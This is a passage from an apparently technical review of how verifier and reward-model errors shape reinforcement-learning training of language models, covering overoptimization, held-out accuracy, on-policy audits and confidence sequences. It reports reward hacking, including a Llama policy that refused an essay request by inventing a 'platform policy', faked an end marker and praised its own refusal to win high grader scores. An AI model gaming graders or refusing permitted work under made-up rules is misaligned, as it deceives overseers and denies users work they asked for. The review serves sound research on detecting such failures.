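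The low accuracy that Zhou imposed also determines how large the inflation can be, because the gap between the acceptance rate and true accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, which was 80% in this experiment. When the model could reason normally, it was right about 84% of the time and the gap after training was 9 points, although the grader still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. With Gemma as both policy and grader, inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

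### Cases in which the figure held

Well before these studies, researchers had described how true quality rises and then falls under optimization against a learned reward. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted curves to this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Two recent experiments show that training does not always move many outputs into the error set.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with a grader that returns the probability that an answer is correct. A grader is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 0.8 are correct. They calibrated the grader on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then kept that calibration fixed. Qwen3-1.7B produced 25,600 answers over 100 training steps, and on these the grader's probabilities differed from the true frequencies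 by an average of about 7 percentage points. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the model's true accuracy. On a separate test, the model improved from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a model trained on the answer key.

The calibration failed in a second experiment, on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly got wrong. The grader gave an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. But it accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout, so the policy had not learned to exploit it. Agnihotri and Kapoor blame the calibration set, which mixed problems of different difficulty. By their account, the failure came from an ordinary change in the prompts and in the share of correct outputs. Their company, FuturixAI, built the grader, and they did only one run per reward.

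Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A second group of runs used about a hundred automatically generated tests per task as the reward. Zhang counted a program as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. Over 400 steps, false positives rose from 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, a change within the noise. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the two groups of runs ended 0.2 points apart.

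Zhang then ran two other model families for 800 steps and again found no growth, though for one family the test would probably have missed a rise of about four points. Close to half of the false positives in the main experiment contained real mistakes. Most of the others were programs that failed the additional tests because those tests were flawed.

In Zhang, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is one minus the precision, stayed flat. The false-positive rate can rise while that share stays constant, as in the simple model. If the policy's pass rate rose from 50% to 60% and 15% of the passes were wrong throughout, the false-positive rate would rise from 13% to 18%. Zhang's result therefore doesn't show whether the tests' false-positive rate changed.

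The way GRPO assigns advantages helps explain the result. Genuine and false passes in the same group get the same advantage, so the update does not move the policy from one to the other. False passes got all of the positive advantage only in groups where no genuine solution passed, which were 12% to 14% of the groups with any pass. Zhang also found that the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training had made existing mistakes more common without introducing new ones.

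The errors in these two experiments differ in several ways from the errors that spread, although no study varied all of these differences separately. One difference is whether a single habit triggers the error on many prompts. The word "Certainly" or a set of headings earns an undeserved reward on almost any question, so training on one prompt carries over to the rest. The gaps in the MBPP tests differ from task to task. On the task with the largest persistent gap, Zhang found 55 different wrong programs that passed. In the terms of Moya and colleagues, when errors have no common feature, the direction that favours them differs little from the direction that favours correct outputs, and both terms of the growth condition are then small.

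Another difference is whether the policy has an easier way to raise its reward than making its mistakes more convincing. Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy could raise its reward by reasoning at greater length, and its reasoning grew just as much when it trained on the answer key. Zhou's policy had little room to reason, and its grader accepted 65% of wrong answers from the start, so more convincing mistakes were the easiest improvement available. A low initial false-positive rate gives some protection because it leaves fewer errors to reinforce, but not much if those errors share a pattern that the policy can learn.

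The length of training also limits what the two favourable results can establish. Su's policy behaved normally for about 400 steps before it found the formatting that GPT-4o favoured, and Agnihotri and Kapoor stopped training after 100 steps.

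## How far held-out accuracy predicts the result of training

A verifier's error rates can change so much during training that, in theory, high held-out accuracy guarantees nothing about the result of training against it. Accuracy may still help a developer predict that result. Experiments can measure how well it does so in practice, but their findings depend on which outputs the evaluators measured accuracy on and what they used to judge the trained policy.

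### What theory rules out

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model with very little error on its training data can still lead to a policy with high regret. Regret is how much less true reward the trained policy gets than the best possible policy. Suppose a reward model scores every output correctly except one wrong output, which gets the top score and turns up once in a million held-out draws. The reward model is 99.9999% accurate, but a policy that maximizes its score without limit will always produce that output.

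Real training has limits, because it starts from a particular policy and stops after some number of steps. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO. They considered a single prompt and a policy that computes the probability of each output from an adjustable number called a logit. In the simplest version of their model, the logit of output $y$ changes at the rate

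$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. An output with a probability of one in a million gets almost no push at first, however high its reward. Shang and colleagues prove that if the wrongly scored outputs are rare enough at the start, a policy trained on the flawed reward stays close to one trained on the true reward for a given length of training. The probability that their proof allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so it protects short runs far better than long ones.

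High accuracy also does not guarantee that a policy learns quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that if the starting policy's outputs all get nearly the same reward, both the reward and the true quality rise slowly. A reward model that gives 0.51 to every correct output and 0.50 to every wrong one ranks every pair correctly, but under the formula above it pushes the policy 100 times more weakly than one that gives 1 and 0. GRPO corrects for this weakness by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

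Held-out accuracy does not account for groups in which every output gets the same reward. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers contains a correct one only 8% of the time, so even an error-free verifier gives the policy nothing to learn from in the other 92% of groups. A policy that succeeds half the time would learn much faster from the same verifier. The verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs would be the same in both cases, because it does not depend on which policy is being trained.

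### Reward errors that do little harm

Some errors lower a reward model's accuracy without harming the policy. Under the formula, an output that scores below the policy's average loses probability whether its score is slightly too low or far too low. The error matters only if the output is one of the best, because training then makes a good output less likely.

An error can even speed up training. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five possible outputs: one best, one mediocre and three bad. The table shows the initial push on each logit when the reward is correct, and when it wrongly gives the mediocre output the same −1 as the bad ones.

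| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Push, correct reward | Push, wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Three bad ones together | 45% | −1 | −0.45 | −0.045 |

With the correct reward, training pushes the policy toward the mediocre output eight times as strongly as toward the best one, because the mediocre output is ten times as common. The policy first moved to the mediocre output and stalled there. With the wrong reward, it moved directly to the best output. Yet the wrong reward has the lower pairwise accuracy, because it gives the mediocre output the same score as the bad ones. If ties count as half correct, its accuracy is 79%, compared with 100% for the correct reward.

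Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model. They gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other and each earned half the reward, the model sometimes learned only the easy one. Rewarding only responses that met both constraints taught the model both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. In the theory, however, reinforcing a mediocre output can help the policy reach the best one if the two are similar.

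### Thirteen reward models and four policies

Shang and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts training results by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models. They ran each combination three times on about 9,800 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with paired responses. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth, both to label the better response in each test pair and to score the language models' outputs before and after training.

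They measured the accuracy of the 13 reward models on two sets of outputs. Accuracy ranged from 78% to 86% on a sample of 500 training prompts with the responses that UltraFeedback supplies, and from 39% to 74% on RewardBench 2 with its labels replaced by ArmoRM's preferences. The table gives rank correlations between accuracy and the policy's gain in true reward, calculated from their published results. A correlation of 1 would mean that a more accurate reward model always produced a larger gain, and −1 that it always produced a smaller one.

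| Policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With only 13 reward models, a correlation between about −0.56 and 0.56 could easily be chance, and the −0.9 is the only one outside that range. For OLMo, the reward model with the highest accuracy on RewardBench 2 produced the smallest gain, and the two least accurate produced the two largest gains.

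Harm-aware accuracy is a version that Shang and colleagues designed from their theory. For a prompt with a better response $y^+$ and a worse response $y^-$, it counts the reward model $r$ as right if

$$r(y^-) < \max\{\,r(y^+),\ \bar r\,\},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score that $r$ gives to the policy's own outputs on that prompt. A misordered pair therefore counts as an error only if the worse response scores at least as high as the policy's average. Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to responses that the policy was unlikely to produce, but this did not consistently help.

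A developer who chose the reward model most accurate on RewardBench 2 would have given up 21% of the largest available gain, averaged over the four policies. Choosing by accuracy on the training prompts would have given up 16%, and choosing by harm-aware accuracy 6%. Each average covers four choices, so the differences are only suggestive.

The reward model internlm2-1.8b-reward was 82.8% accurate on the training prompts, the sixth best of the 13. Training with it lowered the true reward of Llama-3.2-1B by 1.9, while training with the other 12 raised that reward by 0.35 to 0.46. Qwen's true reward also fell with internlm2-1.8b-reward, but the same reward model produced the largest gain of all for OLMo, so no single figure for it could have predicted all three results.

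This reward model's 47% on RewardBench 2, the second-lowest score, was some warning of the failures. But the lowest-scoring model, RM-Gemma-2B at 39%, worked well for training three of the four policies. A developer who discarded both models would have avoided the failures but lost some good options.

### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that model graders with similar agreement on held-out examples produced very different policies when used in training. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 9, that a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to responses. Some of these graders gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers measured each grader's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 held-out examples using Krippendorff's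 alpha, which corrects for chance and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement. They then trained three policies against these graders for up to 1,200 steps.

| Grader | Agreement with the standard | Policy's score from the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, given a scoring guide for each prompt | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the standard's written reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
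| 8B, reasoning, trained on the standard's written reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |
| 4B, reasoning, trained only on the standard's scores | 85.1 | Rises, then falls |

The grader with the highest agreement in the table led to policies that the standard scored poorly. Two 4B graders whose agreement differed by less than a point had opposite results. The 14B grader also did worse than a 4B grader that agreed with the standard less often.

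This result is weaker evidence for reasoning graders than it appears, because Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the successful Llama-3.1-8B policy had stopped answering. Asked for an essay on personal habits, it refused, claiming that a "platform policy" forbade the request. It then wrote a fake end-of-response marker, praised its own refusal, and invented a rule banning what the user had asked for. It used this strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the instructions for the standard, gpt-oss-120b, several times to target the pattern, but it still gave these outputs high scores.

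The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The first Llama policy beat the baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and close to OpenAI's o3, but in only 39% of comparisons on a set of harder prompts. The second, trained against a grader that compares two responses, won 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts, matching o3 on both. The policies that started from Qwen models did less well on the benchmark.

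The graders trained on the standard's reasoning probably also learned its blind spots. Training against them then moved outputs toward errors that the standard also missed, so the scores it gave kept rising. The other graders had errors that the standard did not share, and it marked down the outputs that exploited them. The comparison therefore shows which graders most resembled gpt-oss-120b when policies were trained against them, but not which produced the more useful policy.

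### The evaluator's own accuracy

Measuring a trained policy requires a verifier, and that verifier's accuracy also depends on the outputs it checks. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct outputs from any policy. Policy A is right 70% of the time, and the verifier accepts 10% of its wrong outputs. Policy B is right 40% of the time, but it has learned a style that gets 60% of its wrong outputs accepted. The verifier accepts 69.5% of A's outputs and 74% of B's, so B scores higher even though it is right less often.

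| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 70% | 40% |
| Success rate according to the evaluator | 69.5% | 74% |
| Evaluator's accuracy on this policy's outputs | 93.5% | 62% |

The evaluator ranks B first. If its published accuracy was measured on outputs like A's, readers can't detect the problem from that figure. Using a different model as the evaluator helps only if it does not share the training grader's errors. GPT-4.1 shared enough of them to score an 8-billion-parameter model as high as o3.

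The choice of evaluator, whose judgments are treated as the truth, also changes how well held-out accuracy appears to predict the result of training. Shang and colleagues repeated the Llama-3.2-1B experiment with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the evaluator instead of ArmoRM. The rank correlation between accuracy on the training prompts and the policy's gain, calculated from their results, rose from −0.1 to 0.8. Five of the 13 reward models belong to the same series as the new evaluator, and these five produced the five largest gains and had five of the six highest accuracies. They presumably favor similar outputs to the evaluator, which would raise both their accuracy and the measured gains of the policies they train.

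GPT-4 also compared each trained policy's answers with those of the starting model. For Llama-3.2-3B, the policy trained with the reward model that was least accurate on the training prompts had the highest win rate, 77%, and the policy trained with the most accurate one had the lowest, 65%. GPT-4 makes errors too, so this does not settle which policy is best, but it shows that the result depends on the judge.

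### Judges in mathematics

Problems with known answers avoid much of this difficulty, because researchers can check the final policy's answers against an answer key. Gupta and Joshi collect two comparisons of this kind. In one, training with judges at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while training with judges at least 92% accurate improved it.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *VerifyBench*. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response, and a judge sees the reference answer while it marks a response. They used several verifiers to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested the trained models on three other sets of problems. The four language-model judges scored as follows on the benchmark and on a harder version of it.

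| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 84.3% |

Yan and colleagues report significant gains with the two judges at the bottom of the table and say that weaker judges may degrade the policy. This is the clearest case in which held-out accuracy predicted whether training would improve or degrade the policy, but it rests on one policy and four judges, none with an accuracy between 81% and 92%. The threshold also depends on the benchmark. Someone using only the harder version would have put it somewhere between 52% and 72%.

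The harm is surprising if the judges' errors were random. On a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong responses, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate equals twice the accuracy minus one. This difference is 0.62 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.22 for Llama-3.2-3B. Since both are positive, random errors would slow learning but not reverse it. Either the errors were systematic, as Yan and colleagues suggest in blaming biased rewards, or the judges did worse on the policy's outputs than on the benchmark.

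The other comparison involves xVerify, a family of small models that Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained to decide whether a response matches a reference answer. Every version was more than 95% accurate on the team's own test sets, one of which used questions from benchmarks absent from the training data. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained with xVerify as the reward scored only 0.8 points higher than one trained with Math-Verify, a much less accurate rule-based checker.

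The VerifyBench results suggest why such a large gain in accuracy might improve the result of training so little. Three xVerify models scored 82.5%, 90.4% and 92.0% on the benchmark, compared with 67.0% for Math-Verify. But the benchmark gives equal weight to four types of answer, and the gap is mostly in two of them.

| Type of answer | Math-Verify | xVerify, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 85.6% | 79.6–93.8% |
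| Mathematical expression | 75.6% | 74.4–89.6% |
| Multiple choice | 55.0% | 88.8–95.2% |
| Text | 51.6% | 87.2–90.2% |

If most training problems have numerical answers, a developer gets little of the overall advantage, and the smallest xVerify model may even be worse than the rules. It also matters whether the errors are wrongful rejections or wrongful acceptances. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of responses and wrongly accepted none. Policies can often learn to avoid wrongful rejections, as they did in the planted-error experiments, so removing these errors helps less than one would expect from their number.

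The ranking of two verifiers can also reverse between test sets. Math-Verify is 25 points behind Qwen3-4B on VerifyBench and nearly 4 points ahead on VerifyBench-Hard. Yan and colleagues built the harder set from responses on which five strong language models disagreed, so it contains cases that are difficult for language models but may not be for a rule-based verifier such as Math-Verify.

### What a held-out figure is good for

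Low held-out accuracy is stronger evidence about the result of training than high accuracy. The starting policy's outputs determine the first updates. If a verifier accepts that policy's correct and wrong outputs equally often, which means 50% accuracy on a balanced set, its verdicts carry no information about correctness, and the policy can learn nothing useful from them. Accuracy near 50% on a balanced set of similar outputs is therefore a good reason to reject the verifier. High accuracy on the same outputs is evidence only about early training, before the policy has had time to find the errors that the verifier misses.

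Held-out accuracy can also rank verifiers of the same kind. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of an 8B grader that wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning before scoring. Their agreement with the standard was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, and the standard's scores for the resulting policies improved in roughly the same order. With larger graders that did not reason, the policies' scores also began to fall later. These graders differed mainly in one respect, so more agreement probably meant fewer errors of the same sort. When a rule is compared with a language model, or a grader that reasons with one that does not, a difference of the same few points can reflect a different sort of error, and the planted-error experiments showed how much that can matter.

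Even a fair test set can't reliably rank reward models whose accuracies are too close together. On 500 pairs, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and 11 of the 13 reward models in the experiment by Shang and colleagues scored between 79% and 85% on the training prompts. Most choices a developer would face among the 13 were therefore close to ties. In such cases, a short training run with each candidate, checked against labels from outside the run, is better evidence than held-out accuracy.

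## Measuring the verifier on the policy's own outputs

At any point in training, a developer can measure a verifier's errors on the current policy's outputs instead of guessing how its errors on other generators carry over. The developer samples outputs from the policy, gets reference labels for them from people or a stronger check, and recalculates the true-positive and false-positive rates. This is called an on-policy audit because it uses outputs from the policy as it is at that moment. Few published error rates come from such audits. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all the rates they collected describe fixed sets of outputs.

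*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports verifier accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The policy proposes counterexamples to mathematical statements, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checking program for each statement. One of the researchers independently judged 177 of the policy's proposals and agreed with 99 of the programs' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections. About 2% of the acceptances were wrong, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 7%. The sample pools outputs from several training configurations, so it does not describe any one policy exactly.

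### How many labels, and for how long

If a verifier accepts a fraction $f$ of wrong outputs, the chance of seeing no false acceptance among $n$ wrong outputs is $(1-f)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $f$ is about $3/n$, so a verifier that accepts none of 300 wrong outputs could still have a false-positive rate of 1%. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the developer has to label about 3,000 outputs to find 300 wrong ones, and about 30,000 to rule out a rate of 0.1%. Auditing the false-positive rate therefore takes more labels as the policy improves.

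An error rate too low for an audit to detect can still matter in training. The planted-error experiments ran for 500 steps with 256 outputs per step. If half of those outputs were wrong and the verifier accepted 1% of the wrong ones, training would reward about 640 wrong outputs.

The labels also have to come from a standard that does not share the verifier's mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) scores every output during training with both an exact program and the flawed verifier that supplies the reward, so the gap between them is visible at each step. Dropping one rule changed 10% of all decisions, and an audit without the full set of rules could not have detected the change.

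An audit of one checkpoint can go out of date as training continues. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) repeated a check every 25 training steps in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, using a model grader that marked each response against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models marked the same responses against the same criteria. At each check, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had begun to credit since the last check and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

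| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Share of new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

An early audit of gpt-oss-120b would have stayed roughly right for the whole run, but an early audit of GPT-4o-mini would soon have overstated its accuracy. The panel is itself a verifier and agrees only moderately with human graders, but the two policies also differed on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini lost a quarter of its gain between steps 200 and 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b improved until the end of the run.

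Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no labels. They had the policy write answers with the criteria in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers from the question alone. This likelihood rises as the policy learns the criteria. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so it could help a developer decide when to run another audit.

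### Random audits with known probabilities

Labels take more effort to obtain than verdicts, so a developer will want to combine a few labels with many verdicts. Suppose a verifier accepts 600 of a policy's 1,000 outputs. The developer labels each accepted output with a probability of 20% and each rejected one with a probability of 5%, which gives 120 labelled acceptances and 20 labelled rejections. Of these, 18 acceptances and one rejection are mistakes.

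The verifier accepted 18 of the 37 wrong outputs in the labelled sample, or 49%. This is far too high an estimate of its false-positive rate because the developer labelled accepted outputs at four times the rate of rejected ones. Each labelled acceptance represents five outputs and each labelled rejection represents twenty, so the verifier accepted an estimated 90 wrong outputs and rejected about 380, for a false-positive rate of 19%. The same weights can be used to correct the policy's success rate. The verifier accepted 60% of the outputs, and subtracting 9 points for false acceptances and adding 2 for false rejections gives a success rate of 53%.

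The general form of this calculation is augmented inverse-probability weighting, or AIPW. For each output $i$, let $g_i$ be a guess at the probability that it is correct, based on the verdict and any other cheap information. Let $\varphi_i$ be the probability that the developer labels it, $R_i$ be 1 if the developer does so and 0 otherwise, and $Y_i$ be the label. The estimated success rate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[g_i+\frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(Y_i-g_i)\right].$$

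In the example, $g_i$ was the verdict. Because $R_i/\varphi_i$ averages 1, the guess cancels out on average and leaves $Y_i$. A bad guess makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as the guess for an output does not use that output's own label. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler related method, prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the verifier's average error on a labelled sample from its average verdict. Neither method assumes error rates stay the same across generators.

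Ameur and colleagues compared random audits with the Rogan–Gladen correction in their partly simulated benchmark of four agents. When the correction used the calibration set's exact error rates, its bias reached 0.245 for one agent, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time. With random audits, the bias stayed below 0.003 for every agent, and the intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time.

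An evaluator can also label outputs more often when their correctness is harder to guess. The best labelling probability is proportional to $\sqrt{g_i(1-g_i)}$, which is largest when the guess $g_i$ is near one half. Ameur and colleagues found that this gained little in their simulation, where labelling every output with the same probability gave a variance only about 8% above the best possible. Every output must have some chance of being labelled, because if the evaluator never labels a certain kind of output, the estimate for that kind depends entirely on the guess.

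### Audits that correct the reward

Random audits can also change what a policy learns. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies with GRPO on a weak check that the policies could exploit, and used a stronger check on a limited share of the outputs that passed. In one task, a pass earned a reward of 1.2, and the researchers wanted false passes to average −0.8. They audited only 28% of passes, so they gave each false pass they caught a reward of −5.94 to offset the 1.2 earned by each one they missed.

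The random audit method reduced cheating, but accuracy on new problems ended 6 to 12 points below that of a targeted design with the same audit budget. The targeted design audited the groups with the fewest passes first, because a false pass gets its largest advantage when few other outputs in its group pass. Auditing every pass, which the random method imitates on average, came within about two points of the targeted design, so most of the random method's loss came from the noise in its corrections.

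However, the targeted labels would be a poor basis for measuring the verifier, because groups with many passes might never be audited. A developer who needs both the correction and an error rate has to reserve some labels for a random sample.

Moya and colleagues instead use audits of accepted outputs to correct the policy. The correction pushes the policy away from the errors the audits found, but only in directions that leave the overall growth in accepted outputs unchanged.

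### Looking at the results more than once

Developers who monitor an audit often check the estimate as labels arrive and stop when it looks decisive. An ordinary 95% confidence interval does not allow for this. It has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size fixed in advance, and each further look adds another chance to miss. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, however many times someone looks. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) writes the condition as

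$$P(\theta \in C_t \text{ for all } t) \ge 0.95,$$

where $C_t$ is the interval after $t$ outputs. An ordinary interval has to satisfy it only for a single $t$.

Ameur and colleagues build such a sequence from bets. For each candidate success rate, they subtract the candidate from the AIPW term of each new output. If the candidate is the true rate, the differences average zero, and betting on their sign is a fair game. A gambler who starts with one unit then has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20. At any moment, the interval contains the candidates for which the gambler holds less than 20 units.

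Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 outputs each and checked the intervals after every output. Ordinary confidence intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. The confidence sequence did so in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider.

The guarantee requires the success rate to stay the same throughout the audit. This holds for a frozen policy on independently drawn tasks, but not while the policy is training. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) discusses what can go wrong when the estimated quantity changes. If the quantity is fixed, an analyst can narrow the result by keeping only the values that lie in every interval so far. If it drifts, early and late intervals may have no values in common, and an analyst who then starts again replaces a precise estimate with one that gives almost no information.

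Other confidence sequences allow the quantity being estimated to change. Those in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) track its running average. But if a verifier's false-positive rate is 5% in the first half of an audit and 45% in the second, the running average at the end is 25%, well below the current rate.

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of verifiers for robots, find the same limit in conformal prediction, which uses a held-out set to calculate an error margin for a verifier's score. Training against the verifier invalidates that margin. Continuous recalibration helps, but its guarantee is only asymptotic, so it does not cover any particular checkpoint. To get one for a checkpoint, a developer has to freeze the checkpoint and draw a new sample. A confidence sequence then lets the developer stop labelling as soon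 as the interval is narrow enough.

### A sound checker whose score collapses

Even a fresh sample with perfect labels can mislead a developer who scores the verifier against the wrong standard. Some systems judge an output on several conditions and use a separate checker for each. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies outputs that succeed only if they meet two conditions, $F$ and $M$. In its example with GSM8K math problems, $F$ requires the final answer to be in a box and $M$ requires it to be correct.

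Suppose a developer scores the format checker by its pairwise accuracy over all pairs of a successful and a failed output, with ties as half correct. This figure is also called AUC. Let $q$ be the share of failed outputs that meet $F$, so that they fail only on $M$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

$A_{\text{own}}$ is the checker's accuracy on pairs whose failed output breaks $F$, the condition it is meant to check, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is its accuracy on pairs whose failed output meets $F$. A perfect format checker has $A_{\text{own}} = 1$ but $A_{\text{cross}} = 1/2$, because when the failed output meets $F$, both outputs have a box and the checker rates them equally. If $q$ is the share of pairs whose failed output meets $F$, the checker's overall accuracy is $1-q/2$. As a policy learns to use the box, $q$ rises and this accuracy falls towards one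 half.

| GSM8K problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a box | 42% | 98% |
| Answers in a box and correct | 30% | 65% |
| Failed outputs that had a box ($q$) | 16% | 96% |
| Format checker's AUC | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| A perfect format checker's AUC | 0.922 | 0.519 |
| Format checker's $A_{\text{own}}$ | 0.997 | 0.995 |

The policy more than doubled its success rate, and the checker recognised a missing box as well as before. But the checker's on-policy score fell almost to chance.

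Knowing $q$ does not always make the score informative about $A_{\text{own}}$. Since $A_{\text{cross}}$ lies between 0 and 1, the formula limits $A_{\text{own}}$ to a range. Before training, the range was about 0.90 to 1. After training it was 0 to 1, so a perfect format checker and a useless one could both have produced the score. A real failure can lower the score in the same way. In one experiment on engine designs, a generator exploited a checker, which estimated a 0.9999 probability that the generator's designs were feasible when only 1.8% were.

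The on-policy score can also rank two checkers in the wrong order. A worse checker of $F$ may happen to pick up some information about $M$, and this gives it an advantage on the pairs that become more common as $q$ rises. It overtakes the better checker when $q$ exceeds

$$q^*=\frac{\Delta_{\text{own}}}{\Delta_{\text{own}}+\Delta_{\text{cross}}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ is the better checker's lead in $A_{\text{own}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cross}}$ is the worse checker's lead in $A_{\text{cross}}$. In the engine designs, a learned checker of feasibility trailed a perfect one by 0.034 in $A_{\text{own}}$ and led it by 0.019 in $A_{\text{cross}}$, so the crossing was at 0.64. At the measured $q$ of 0.97, the learned checker scored 0.532 and the perfect one 0.515.

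### Refreshing a checker on the wrong outputs

A developer who sees a checker's score fall may retrain it on the policy's latest outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested the effect of this retraining on a benchmark in which language models design signal-processing programs for heart recordings. A program satisfies $F$ if it is valid and stays within limits on delay, computation and memory. The original checkers of $F$ were perfect. The table gives their AUC for $F$ itself on outputs the policies produced before training, when violations were still common.

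| Checker | Llama, neural network | Llama, decision trees | Phi, neural network | Phi, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Retrained on overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| Retrained on correct labels for $F$ | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Retrained on correct labels for $F$, with old outputs added | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

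Retraining on overall success did the most damage because it taught the checker to predict both $M$ and $F$. Correct labels for $F$ prevented most of the damage, but not all. The trained policies had nearly stopped violating $F$, so the new data contained few examples of what the checker had to reject. The on-policy score was not a reliable measure of the damage, since retraining on overall success raised it in two settings and lowered it in the other two.

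The checkers retrained on overall success also performed worse in other uses. Their AUC fell by 0.29 to 0.51 on outputs from Gemma, which had played no part in the retraining. When they screened candidates for best-of-16 selection, the share of selected programs that violated the limits rose by 1 to 6 percentage points. A rule to retrain whenever the on-policy score fell by 0.05 would have replaced a perfect checker in all four settings.

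The repair in the last row of the table restored the missing violations by adding as many outputs from the untrained policy as there were new ones. A developer can also measure the checker directly on its own failures. In the heart-recording data, estimating $A_{\text{own}}$ with a typical error of 0.05 took about 20 such failures. Finding them takes labelling about 25 failed outputs when $q$ is 0.16 and about 400 when it is 0.95. If the policy no longer violates $F$, labelling more new outputs won't help. The developer then has to mix stored violations back in, preferably in two known proportions, which gives two equations to solve for $A_{\text{own}}$ and $A_{\text{cross}}$.

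Stored failures can also go out of date, because a new generator may break the same rule in a different way. In one test, $A_{\text{own}}$ was 0.965 on the original data and 0.821 on outputs from a different distribution. An audit set therefore needs old failures, so that the checker keeps catching them, and recent ones, to cover the policy's new kinds of error.

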